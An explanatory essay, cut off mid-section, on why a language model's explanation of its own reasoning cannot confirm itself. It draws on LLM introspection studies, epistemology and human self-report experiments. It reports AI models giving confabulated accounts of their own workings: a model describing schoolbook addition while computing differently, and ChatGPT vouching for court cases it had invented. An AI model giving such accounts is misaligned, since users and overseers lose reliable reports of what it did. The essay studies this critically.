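# Why an AI model's report of its own thinking is not independent evidence

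## Why a self-report cannot confirm itself

A self-report is a speaker's statement about their own inner states or processes, such as "my tooth hurts," "I chose this one because of its price," or "I got the sum by carrying the one." Psychologists have long used self-reports as data about people. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too. When a user asks a chatbot how it reached an answer, it usually gives a fluent paragraph of steps and reasons. The same network whose workings are in question produces that paragraph and any further paragraph the user requests to check it.

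An explanation is plausible if it sounds like a good account of how someone might reach the answer, and faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the answer. A student who copied from a neighbour can still give the teacher a flawless derivation, which is plausible but not faithful. Psychologists use the term confabulation for an account that sounds sincere but that the speaker made up instead of observing their own thought process. Fluency, detail and confidence all make an explanation more plausible, but they are not direct evidence of whether it is faithful.

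### From text to activations and back

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists using its weights, which are values fixed by training, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers that the network computes along the way are called activations. The network uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate the chain of thought by this same procedure, and they also use it to generate any explanation that a user requests afterwards.

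The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the network computes new activations for each text. A network encodes a piece of information (or has a representation of it) when its activations hold the information in some definite form and later steps use it. The same information can take different forms, just as a shop can record a day's takings as one total or as a list of separate sales. Activations can also hold information that no later step uses, which doesn't count as encoded under this definition.

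Researchers look for encodings with probes, small classifiers trained to read a specified property from activations. To test whether the network uses the information a probe reads, they use interventions, changing the activations directly and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. A simpler tool is the input-only baseline, a predictor that sees only the input text. If the predictor matches a model's reports about its internal states, the reports did not require access to those states.

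### What a self-report can draw on

Suppose a user asks a model how it added two numbers. The answer can come from four sources: the input, human explanations in the model's training data, the model's own earlier output, and the internal state that the question is about. The report is introspection only if it comes from that internal state, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

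A model can appear to know its own activations when it is inferring the answer from the input. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's activations as it processed short first-person descriptions of actions, some of them ethical violations. They then showed the model labelled examples and had it predict the labels of new descriptions. Its success looked like knowledge of its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-ran the test with controls, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the labels came from the main direction in which the activations varied. For these, simple classifiers matched or beat the model using only the numbers that represent the input tokens before any layer processes them. Other labels came from a probe for ethical violations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels, so that it picked out an arbitrary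 direction in the activations with no tie to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Although the labels were computed from the model's activations, the model could predict them only as far as the text revealed them.

A model can also draw on human explanations when it reports its own thinking. Training text contains many descriptions of how people add, and a model that has learned them can produce one whatever method it uses itself. Such a report may even be true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned the phrase in training and not because it inspected its own architecture. Lindsey counts such a report as accurate but ungrounded.

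The clearest case of a self-report based on earlier output concerns temperature, a setting that governs how randomly the model picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a finding by Song and colleagues that models' reports of their own temperature follow the style of the text they have generated, not the actual setting. A model can therefore name its temperature correctly without reading the setting, and anyone with the same text could have made the same guess.

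The temperature report lacks privileged access, which is information about a system's internal state that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* illustrates this with hunger, which a hungry person feels but others must infer from a face, a remark or a physiological measurement. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) builds on Lindsey's definition and sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, so that a change in the inner state would change the report. The state's influence on the report must stay internal, which excludes inference from the model's own earlier words. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the inner state as such, not from a direct translation of the state into language.

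The fourth requirement matters much more to whether models have self-awareness than to whether their reports are evidence. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. They point out that the rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything as such. Its output would be good evidence of tampering, even though the rule would be a poor case of introspection.

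### Two networks with one behaviour

Two networks small enough to work through by hand can show why a model's self-report cannot confirm its own accuracy. The argument does not assume that models are careless or deceptive.

Each network takes two numbers, computes two hidden values from them, multiplies each hidden value by an output weight, and adds the results. The copying network copies its inputs into its hidden values and adds them only in the last step. The early-adding network puts the sum of the inputs into its left hidden value and a copy of the second input into its right one.

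| | Copying network | Early-adding network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values for input (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output | 1×1 + 1×2 = 3 | 1×3 + 0×2 = 3 |
| Output after adding 1 to the right-hand hidden value | 4 | 3 |

The two networks give the same output for any inputs a and b, not just (1, 2). The copying network outputs a + b from the hidden values (a, b), and the early-adding network outputs a + b from the hidden values (a + b, b). We therefore cannot tell them apart by their outputs, however many sums we test. But only the early-adding network holds the sum in a single hidden unit before the output.

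Now give both networks the power of speech by attaching the same talking component to each, one that receives only the question and the network's output. Ask whether a single hidden unit holds the sum. The two replies must be identical. If both are "yes", the copying network has misdescribed itself, and if both are "no", the early-adding network has. The argument generalises:

1. A network's self-reports are part of its output.
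2. Networks that give the same output for every input therefore give the same self-reports.
3. Some networks that give the same output for every input encode the same information differently.
4. Therefore, where two such networks differ in their encoding, any definite report on the point of difference is false of at least one of them.

A language model outputs probabilities, from which a program draws the text, so "identical reports" in the second step means that the networks have the same probability of producing each report. A reader who has only the report, or even the rest of the model's behaviour as well, still cannot tell which kind of network produced it. John Anderson made an argument of this form about human mental representation in the 1970s.

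The third premise carries most of the weight, and it is a theorem for networks of the simple kind in the example. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, set out the recipe. Let W₁ be the table of weights that turns inputs into hidden values and W₂ the table that turns hidden values into outputs. Choose any invertible table Q, meaning one whose effect another table can undo, and replace the weights as follows:

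W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

The hidden values change but the output stays the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. With Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the recipe turns the copying network into the early-adding one. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) describes simpler ways to change the hidden values without changing the output: reordering the units of a layer, rescaling weights, or flipping signs, with matching changes in later layers.

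Alternative encodings would matter little in practice if training pushed every network that learns a task towards the same one. Braun and colleagues' results on this are mixed. In one demonstration, they took a network that had to link items to their places in a hierarchy and chose its weights so that the items' hidden values, plotted as points, traced the outline of an elephant. The network still solved the task. They show that neither robustness to noise in the input nor good performance on new cases forces a network to use a particular encoding. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow the choice, because the task then determines the pattern of similarities among the hidden values. Even so, for the adding task, their formula for the solutions with the smallest weights yields networks that keep the sum and drop the separate inputs, but the sum may occupy one hidden unit or spread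 over both. The networks' behaviour would therefore still not show whether a single unit holds the sum, which is the question put to the talking networks.

Anyone who can inspect the two networks internally can easily tell them apart. The hidden values can be read directly, and an intervention also distinguishes the networks. Adding 1 to the right-hand hidden value raises the copying network's output to 4 but leaves the early-adding network's output at 3. Results from a probe alone need careful interpretation. A probe can recover the sum from either network, because it can do the adding itself. It can also recover the second input from the early-adding network's right-hand unit, even though the output does not depend on that unit at all.

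### What the argument leaves standing

Self-reports can still be informative. Both small networks could truthfully report that the sum is 3, but their identical words don't show the form in which each network holds that sum. More generally, a report cannot confirm itself, because a network of which it is false could have produced the same words. This argument leaves open how often reports match inner states in the networks that people actually build. A trained model's reports may well depend on its inner states in a regular way, and experiments can test whether they do.

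Sarkar (2024) makes a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Sarkar argues that a model produces an explanation through another run of next-token prediction, as it does any other output. If that run has no access to the facts about how the model produced its answer, the explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Sarkar proposes calling the result an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it purports to describe.

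The conditional is right, but its conclusion depends heavily on whether the condition holds. When a transformer computes a new token, it draws on intermediate results from its processing of earlier ones, so some trace of the activations behind the answer is still available when it generates the explanation. Observing that an explanation is an output doesn't settle whether the network uses that trace when it describes itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds mixed evidence for privileged access, with some models predicting their own behaviour better than an outside model can and others showing no such advantage when they judge whether sentences are grammatical.

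### Checking a source against itself

In 2023 lawyers in New York submitted a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. Sarkar recounts that they had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. This check could not have caught the error, because whatever led the model to invent a case could equally lead it to say that the case was real.

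Philosophers call this kind of failure epistemic circularity, a term they owe to William Alston. An argument is epistemically circular when it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

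The best-known modern example is Jonathan Vogel's. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She compares that belief with the reading and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this for many days, she has a record without a single error and concludes that the gauge is reliable. But every entry in the record checks the gauge's reading against a belief she got from the gauge. Vogel used the story to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps seems justified on that theory, yet almost nobody thinks she has learned anything about her gauge.

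Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes Roxanne's procedure, which he calls bootstrapping, from a more direct one, self-verification. In his example of self-verification, Raymond visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes it. A user who asks a chatbot whether its explanation was faithful is in Raymond's position. A user who collects many of its explanations, finds each convincing, and comes to trust the next is closer to Roxanne's position.

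Opinions differ on where the fault lies. Barnett argues that Roxanne and Raymond were wrong to trust an unexamined source on any subject, and that asking a source about itself is not a special mistake. This diagnosis is attractive because it means that evidence from elsewhere could repair the defect in self-reports. But if nobody may rely on a source before establishing that it is reliable, and establishing this always takes another source, the checking never ends and knowledge of any kind begins to look impossible.

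Titelbaum's diagnosis in *Tell Me You Love Me* applies more directly to experiments. He argues that an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. Roxanne knows before she starts that she will write down a match whatever the gauge reads, so her notebook would look just as flawless if the gauge were broken. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and holds that no correct theory of justification should allow one. He also notes that some objections to Roxanne's method are based on her not having checked the gauge independently, for instance with a dipstick, and that very little has been said about what "independent" requires.

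Alston, who named the problem, denied that circularity makes an argument for a source's reliability useless. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) uses sense perception as its main example. If you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the window, I can confirm it by looking. I could use a photograph instead, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston suspected that every argument for the reliability of the senses depends on the senses in this way. He called a source "basic" when every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability must draw premises from the source itself, and he thought it plausible that memory, reasoning and introspection are basic too. But if a perceptual belief is justified simply because it rests on experience and nothing overrides it, then a person can have good premises before knowing that perception is reliable, and can reason from them to its reliability.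 The argument still cannot rationally persuade someone who truly doubts the source. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston conceded that one could say as much for crystal-ball gazing: if it is reliable, its track record can show that it is. Lynch and Silva have since argued that his position has even worse consequences than he thought.

Even if Alston is right, his principle does little to support a language model's self-reports, for two reasons. First, it covers only beliefs that nothing overrides, and there is plenty to override trust in these reports. One well-documented model, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition while its activations followed a different one. A circular argument cannot remove that kind of doubt, because the doubt already covers its premises. Second, a model's self-report is not a basic source. We may have no way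 to check the senses without relying on them, but people who hold a neural network's weights can examine its activations, which are numbers in a computer's memory that they can copy and alter. Interpreting those numbers is hard and can go wrong, but it does not have to start from what the model outputs about itself. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm its own account is not using that independent check.

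In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by remembering a page of the timetable. This works only if the remembered page is correct, and nothing tests whether it is. "Justification consists in appealing to something independent", he writes, and he compares the check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. The copies will agree whether or not the paper is right, so their agreement shows only that the press was working.

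### How much a report is worth

One can put a number on what the second newspaper lacks. The evidential weight of a report is the ratio of two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

P(report | state present) / P(report | state absent)

The numerator is the probability of getting the report from a system that has the inner state, and the denominator is the probability of getting it from a system without that state. Multiplying the prior odds that the system has the state by this ratio gives the odds we should assign after seeing the report.

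When asked whether they carried a digit while adding, 95 of 100 systems that did might correctly report it. If 95 of 100 systems that used another method also report carrying, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the report doesn't change the odds that a system carried. A denial doesn't change them either, since 5 systems in each group deny carrying. If only 19 of the systems that used another method reported carrying, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.19 = 5, and a person who began at even odds should move to 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent, after a report of carrying.

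The ratio depends on which of the four sources a report comes from. A model that has learned a description of carrying from human textbooks will give that description whether or not it carries, and the same is true if the wording of the question suggests the description. Reports that come only from these sources have a ratio near 1, even when they are accurate. A report is evidence of a state only to the extent that the state affects the report. The copying and early-adding networks are the limiting case, where the reports cannot differ and the ratio is exactly 1.

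On Barnett's island, a knight asked whether he is a knight says "yes". A knave also says "yes", because the correct answer is "no" and he lies. A fool says "yes" half the time. A "yes" is therefore equally likely from a knight or a knave, and twice as likely from a knight as from a fool. If Raymond thought the three equally likely beforehand, the answer should raise his confidence in "knight" from 33 to 40 per cent, and his confidence in "knave" by the same amount. Self-verification can thus help to exclude a source that answers at random, but not one that is systematically wrong. When reports that a model has learned from human explanations are wrong, they are likely to be systematically wrong.

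How much a second, agreeing report adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first report's errors. Suppose each report has a likelihood ratio of 5. If their errors are independent given the true state, the ratios multiply to 25, and even odds become a probability of about 96 per cent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the combined ratio is still 5. Asking the same model ten times falls somewhere between these cases, probably nearer to repetition, because the random draws vary from one answer to the next but the weights stay the same.

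Nobody can estimate these ratios from reports alone. To count how many carriers reported being carriers, someone must first identify the carriers without asking them. That requires ground truth, meaning facts about what is inside them that were learned some other way. This is the same problem as in Titelbaum's question about the dipstick.

### What makes a second source independent

A check is independent of a report when its errors have different causes from the report's errors. Using a different machine or speaker does not guarantee this. Two language models from rival companies can share a false belief about how language models add because they learned from much the same human writing. In that case, their agreement is not independent evidence. An independent check must still be connected to its subject, just as a dipstick must touch the fuel to measure its level.

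The philosopher of science Ian Hacking gave the classic example of independent evidence supporting a finding in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Blood platelets show small dark dots under an electron microscope. These might be real structures in the cell or artefacts of the instrument or the sample preparation. Biologists looked at the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope and found the same arrangement of dots. An electron microscope forms its image by passing a beam of electrons through the sample, while a fluorescence microscope collects light from dyed parts of the sample, so the two have hardly any physics in common. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if such different processes produced the same false picture. The argument works even if neither microscope is assumed to be trustworthy, as long as whatever might cause an error in one is unlikely to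 cause the same error in the other.

Hacking's biologists had a second microscope, but scientists sometimes have no accepted instrument at all, as the sociologist Harry Collins pointed out. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported signals of gravitational waves from large aluminium bars. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing, which could mean either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were poor. To tell which detectors were good, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, and to find that out they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress, and he concluded that scientists escape it through negotiation and judgement, not through the experiment itself. Anyone who builds a tool for reading a network's activations can face the same problem, because if the tool and the model's self-report disagree, someone has to decide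 which is wrong.

The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that researchers can avoid this circle by calibrating a detector on a known signal before they trust it with an unknown one. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into the bars and compared methods of analysing the output, and their own method picked out the pulses better than Weber's did. They could run this test without knowing whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. Researchers can likewise put a known state into a neural network's activations, or train a network to have a known internal feature, and see whether a tool finds it. They can use the same procedure to test self-reports and measure their likelihood ratio.

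Collins pointed out that calibration assumes the detector responds to the artificial signal as it would to the real one. Weber defended his method by arguing that real gravitational waves might not have the shape of his critics' pulses. The same worry applies to networks, because a state that a researcher has planted may be larger, cleaner or stranger than anything that arises when the network works undisturbed. Some approaches avoid planting anything. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to test whether a model's decision and its report of that decision share internal computation, without reading the content of the report. Such a test can go wrong, but not because the report is persuasive. A report could also share computation with the decision and still describe it wrongly, so a positive result would show that the report is connected to the process, but not that it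 is true.

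## People explaining their own choices

Psychologists were checking people's explanations of their own choices against outside evidence decades before anyone could ask a language model for one. Usually, an experimenter changes one feature of a situation for some participants but not others, and compares what the two groups do. If the groups behave differently, the feature mattered, even if the participants don't think so. The experimenter then asks the participants whether the feature affected what they did.

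### Influences that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and added their own. In the most famous one, they posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

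In another experiment, researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. Learning "ocean-moon", for instance, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

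Any one of these students may have explained their answer correctly. If a cue raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who say it would have done so anyway. The error is visible only across the group, because the cues account for about half of the expected answers but almost none of the explanations mention them. When Nisbett and Wilson asked about the cues directly, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. But their agreement did not indicate which cues had worked, since it correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual influence across the eight words.

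People also make the opposite mistake of citing an influence that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and left out a description of the baby's messy crib for some of them. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

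Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute what the stockings study shows about awareness. Following Smith and Miller, they suggest that shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and compare each pair with the one before, preferring the current pair if it is no worse. Because the four pairs are identical, this rule always selects the rightmost one. A shopper who follows it can truthfully say she chose by quality, because position affects only the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. To demonstrate an unconscious influence, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask shoppers about the comparison rule and hear them deny using it, but they did not ask.

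This is a good objection to the claim that position influenced the shoppers unconsciously, but it does less to defend their explanations. The suggested rule favours the later of two equal pairs, which puts the right-most pair ahead. The shoppers instead named qualities of the stockings, which cannot explain a preference among identical pairs. Someone who had only their explanations would conclude that the stockings on the right were better made.

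Newell and Shanks argue that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences in any of the areas of decision research they review. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree about an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all. The outcome of this dispute does not change the value of self-reports as evidence, because an explanation that omits a cause is incomplete whether the cause was unconscious or the speaker just didn't think it worth mentioning.

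### The observer control

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why" questions by judging which causes are plausible, using theories of behaviour they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering the process itself. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. On this account, he uses his private knowledge only to check that the people he most dislikes were not there.

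Under this theory, a report is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Norman Maier published an experiment in 1931 that illustrates this and was a forerunner of recent tests that hide hints in a language model's exam questions. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them credited the hint. But Maier had first shown some people another cue, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them credited the useless cue and denied that the moving cord had helped. This casts doubt on the reports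 that correctly credited the moving cord, since those people might also have named the useless cue if they had seen it.

If explanations come from shared theories, people who never took part in an experiment should give the same explanations as those who did. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had had a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured the actual effect of a detail as the difference between the average ratings with and without it. They also asked a group of observers, who had not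 seen the file, how each detail would affect such ratings, for example how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

The table gives the correlations. A value of 1 means two patterns match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they tend to run in opposite directions.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
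|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants accurately reported what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but observers who had never seen the file predicted the actual effects even more accurately, with a correlation of 0.98. Without that comparison, the participants' accuracy would look like a clear case of introspection. The observers are the human counterpart of an input-only baseline, so a speaker's accuracy is evidence of introspection only if it exceeds theirs. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to define awareness by this standard, reserving the word for a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers".

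Agreement with observers doesn't prove that participants lacked access to their own reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises the comparison as confounded, and the intelligence ratings show one way it could be. A participant who observed her own reasons would agree with an observer who had a good theory, because both would be right. The other three ratings are stronger evidence against access, because the two groups agreed closely on answers that were mostly wrong, which a shared theory can explain but accurate introspection cannot. A shared guess about what the researchers wanted to hear might also explain that agreement, which is another of the paper's criticisms. The correlations also compare averages over only five details, so they could hide individuals whose reports were more accurate.

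### Reasons for a choice they had not made

Experiments that compare groups cannot identify which participants gave a false explanation. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual false explanations. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

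In three of each person's 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick. He had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each visible one. After the participant pointed to a photograph, he laid both pictures face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, using his sleeve to cover the chosen card. About two seconds after the faces disappeared from view, the participant picked up a picture of the woman they had rejected and explained why they had preferred her.

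Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The researchers then interviewed them with increasingly specific questions, finally describing the trick and letting anyone who now claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped pictures. Including all detections from these interviews, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Hall and colleagues got much the same result with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). People tasted or smelled the sample they had not chosen, explained why they preferred it, and detected no more than a third of the swaps.

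Some of the reasons must have been invented. One person who had chosen a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair, which was a feature of the picture he was now holding. Other reasons came from the original choice. One person holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen her for her smile. Many reasons, such as the person's nose or personality, could apply to either face, so they cannot be classed as true or false.

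Johansson and colleagues also compared the explanations people gave after swaps with those they gave after ordinary trials. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The two sets of explanations did not differ in length, in the amount of laughter, or in how often people had no reason to offer. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

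This similarity could mean that ordinary explanations are mostly truthful but confidence and detail do not distinguish them from invented ones, or that many ordinary explanations are invented too. The experiment cannot settle which, because we can tell that an explanation was invented only when the pictures were swapped. When people are holding the picture they chose, a reason made up on the spot fits it just as well as a remembered one.

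The result has limits, because failing to notice a trick is partly a failure of attention or memory, and the researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to look out for them. The participants were also wrong about their own vigilance, since 84 per cent of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed if someone had swapped the pictures.

### Asking at another time or in another way

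Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as scientific data, argued that the value of these reports depends on when and how a researcher asks for them. People who think aloud during a task report what they are attending to at that moment, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. People who explain a choice afterwards have to rely on memory and may fill the gaps by inference, especially when asked why. On this view, the experiments are evidence only against the reliability of explanations given after the fact.

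Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate about their own mental processes. Testing that, they wrote, would mean interrupting people in the middle of a process, alerting them to watch it, and coaching them in introspection. But they also distinguished the thoughts that pass through a person's mind from the process that produces them. One of Maier's subjects, a professor of psychology, said that the pendulum solution had come to him along with images of monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have had these images, and they may even have helped, but reporting them does not explain how he solved the problem. Thinking aloud has the same limitation, since it can give a good record of what someone was attending to and still leave out what they were not.

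In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students, adding something close to coaching. For two of the three planned swaps, the interviewer handed over the picture and asked for reasons as before. For the other, the interviewer put the picture face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes guiding the student back to the moment of choice, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never why. The student then turned the picture over. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without one. The long delay should have made the swaps harder to detect, so many students evidently still remembered the chosen face in cases where an ordinary question would not have brought the memory out.

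Petitmengin and colleagues suspect that people who are asked "why" simply comment on the picture in front of them. This would explain why explanations of real and swapped choices look so similar. Their own result calls for some caution because the interviewers knew which pictures were swapped. The team replied that they could check in the transcripts that the interviewers gave no hints about the faces, but a transcript does not record every cue an interviewer can give.

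Another difficulty is that students could detect the swap by remembering which face they had chosen, without knowing why they had chosen it. They described their choices in detail. Some said they had mentally laid one face over the other like a tracing, and one said her gaze had travelled clockwise around a face. Petitmengin and colleagues take the high detection rate as support for these descriptions, but it is indirect support at best, since someone can remember a face correctly and still be wrong about how they examined it. The researchers suggest in a footnote that such descriptions could be compared with recordings of eye movements. This would check the process itself independently, but their experiment did not include it.

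### Weights that people report correctly

Some later experiments test what people say about the process, and their results are more favourable to self-reports. Newell and Shanks cite three from the 1980s in which participants did better than observers, and call Nisbett and Wilson's claim that observers do just as well "far too strong". *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Researchers have also set this task for language models.

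The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices alone. If someone keeps taking the larger home despite its worse kitchen, size must matter more to them than the kitchen does. The researchers tested the method on choices generated by artificial decision-makers with known weights and confirmed that the method recovered those weights. They then calculated the correlation between each participant's reported and estimated weights. It averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which makes a near-perfect correlation easy to achieve. Without the single-attribute participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

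People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified the whole set of shortcuts they had used, such as considering only one attribute, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Older studies had also found less insight into weights. Morris and colleagues think this is partly because those studies assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes in the textbook manner. Only 40 per cent of the participants in their own study did so, and an accurate report from anyone else would look inaccurate if judged against that assumption.

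A high correlation alone is not evidence of introspection, for the reason the job-applicant experiment made clear. Nisbett and Wilson had called for a control in such studies, suspecting that a stockbroker would describe his own weights no more accurately than his neighbour's. Morris and colleagues ran a demanding version of this control, in which each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for estimating that person's weights accurately. The participants had no such incentive, but their correlations were still higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

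This puts the observers at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. An attentive outsider could therefore achieve much of the participants' accuracy about homes, and only the remainder is evidence of a private source. That source might be introspection or a theory that people hold about themselves in particular. Someone from Manhattan could infer that she cares little about space without observing her own decisions. If participants relied on such inferences, observers from a similar background should have had an advantage. They did not, which counts against theories tied to people's backgrounds, though not against more personal ones.

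These findings are consistent with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them only about plainly visible attributes that anyone would accept as reasons. They did not test for an influence such as position, which participants would have had no reason to consider. People can accurately report the relative importance of the factors they weighed and still miss an influence they did not consider.

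Results may also vary with the subject of the choice. In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) compared the attribute that people ranked as most important with the one that seemed to matter most in their choices. The two matched for only 12.9 per cent of 471 participants, little better than the 11 per cent expected by chance with nine attributes. But each person made only 27 choices, too few to estimate reliably how much each attribute mattered to them, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the estimates and not in the reports.

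People in the study of homes did better than experts had expected. Morris and colleagues described the study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Participants' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. Neither reasoning ability nor people's questionnaire ratings of their own capacity for self-reflection and insight predicted who was accurate. The researchers needed the record of participants' choices to tell whose reports to trust, because asking people how well they knew themselves would not have shown it.

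## People describing their mental images

People asked how many windows their home has often say that they pictured the house and counted. They are describing something present in the mind at that moment, unlike the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. But their report covers only what the image shows, not the form in which the brain holds it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued over whether the brain holds mental images as something like pictures or something like descriptions.

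Psychologists had learned from an older dispute not to expect introspection to settle questions about mental images. In the early 1900s, researchers in Oswald Külpe's laboratory at Würzburg reported conscious thoughts that contained no images. Edward Titchener ran similar experiments in America with observers he had trained himself, and they reported faint images and bodily sensations instead. Most of the observers were researchers in the laboratory running the experiments, and sometimes the professor was one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, people noticed at the time that each laboratory's results fitted its director's views. Nobody could check either set of reports, and many psychologists gave up on the subject.

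### Timing what people imagine

Psychologists began to take mental imagery seriously again when they found ways to measure it. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Each drawing showed a rigid arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object at different orientations. In the other half, the objects were mirror images, which no rotation can align, so participants could not tell them apart by spotting a feature that only one object had. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

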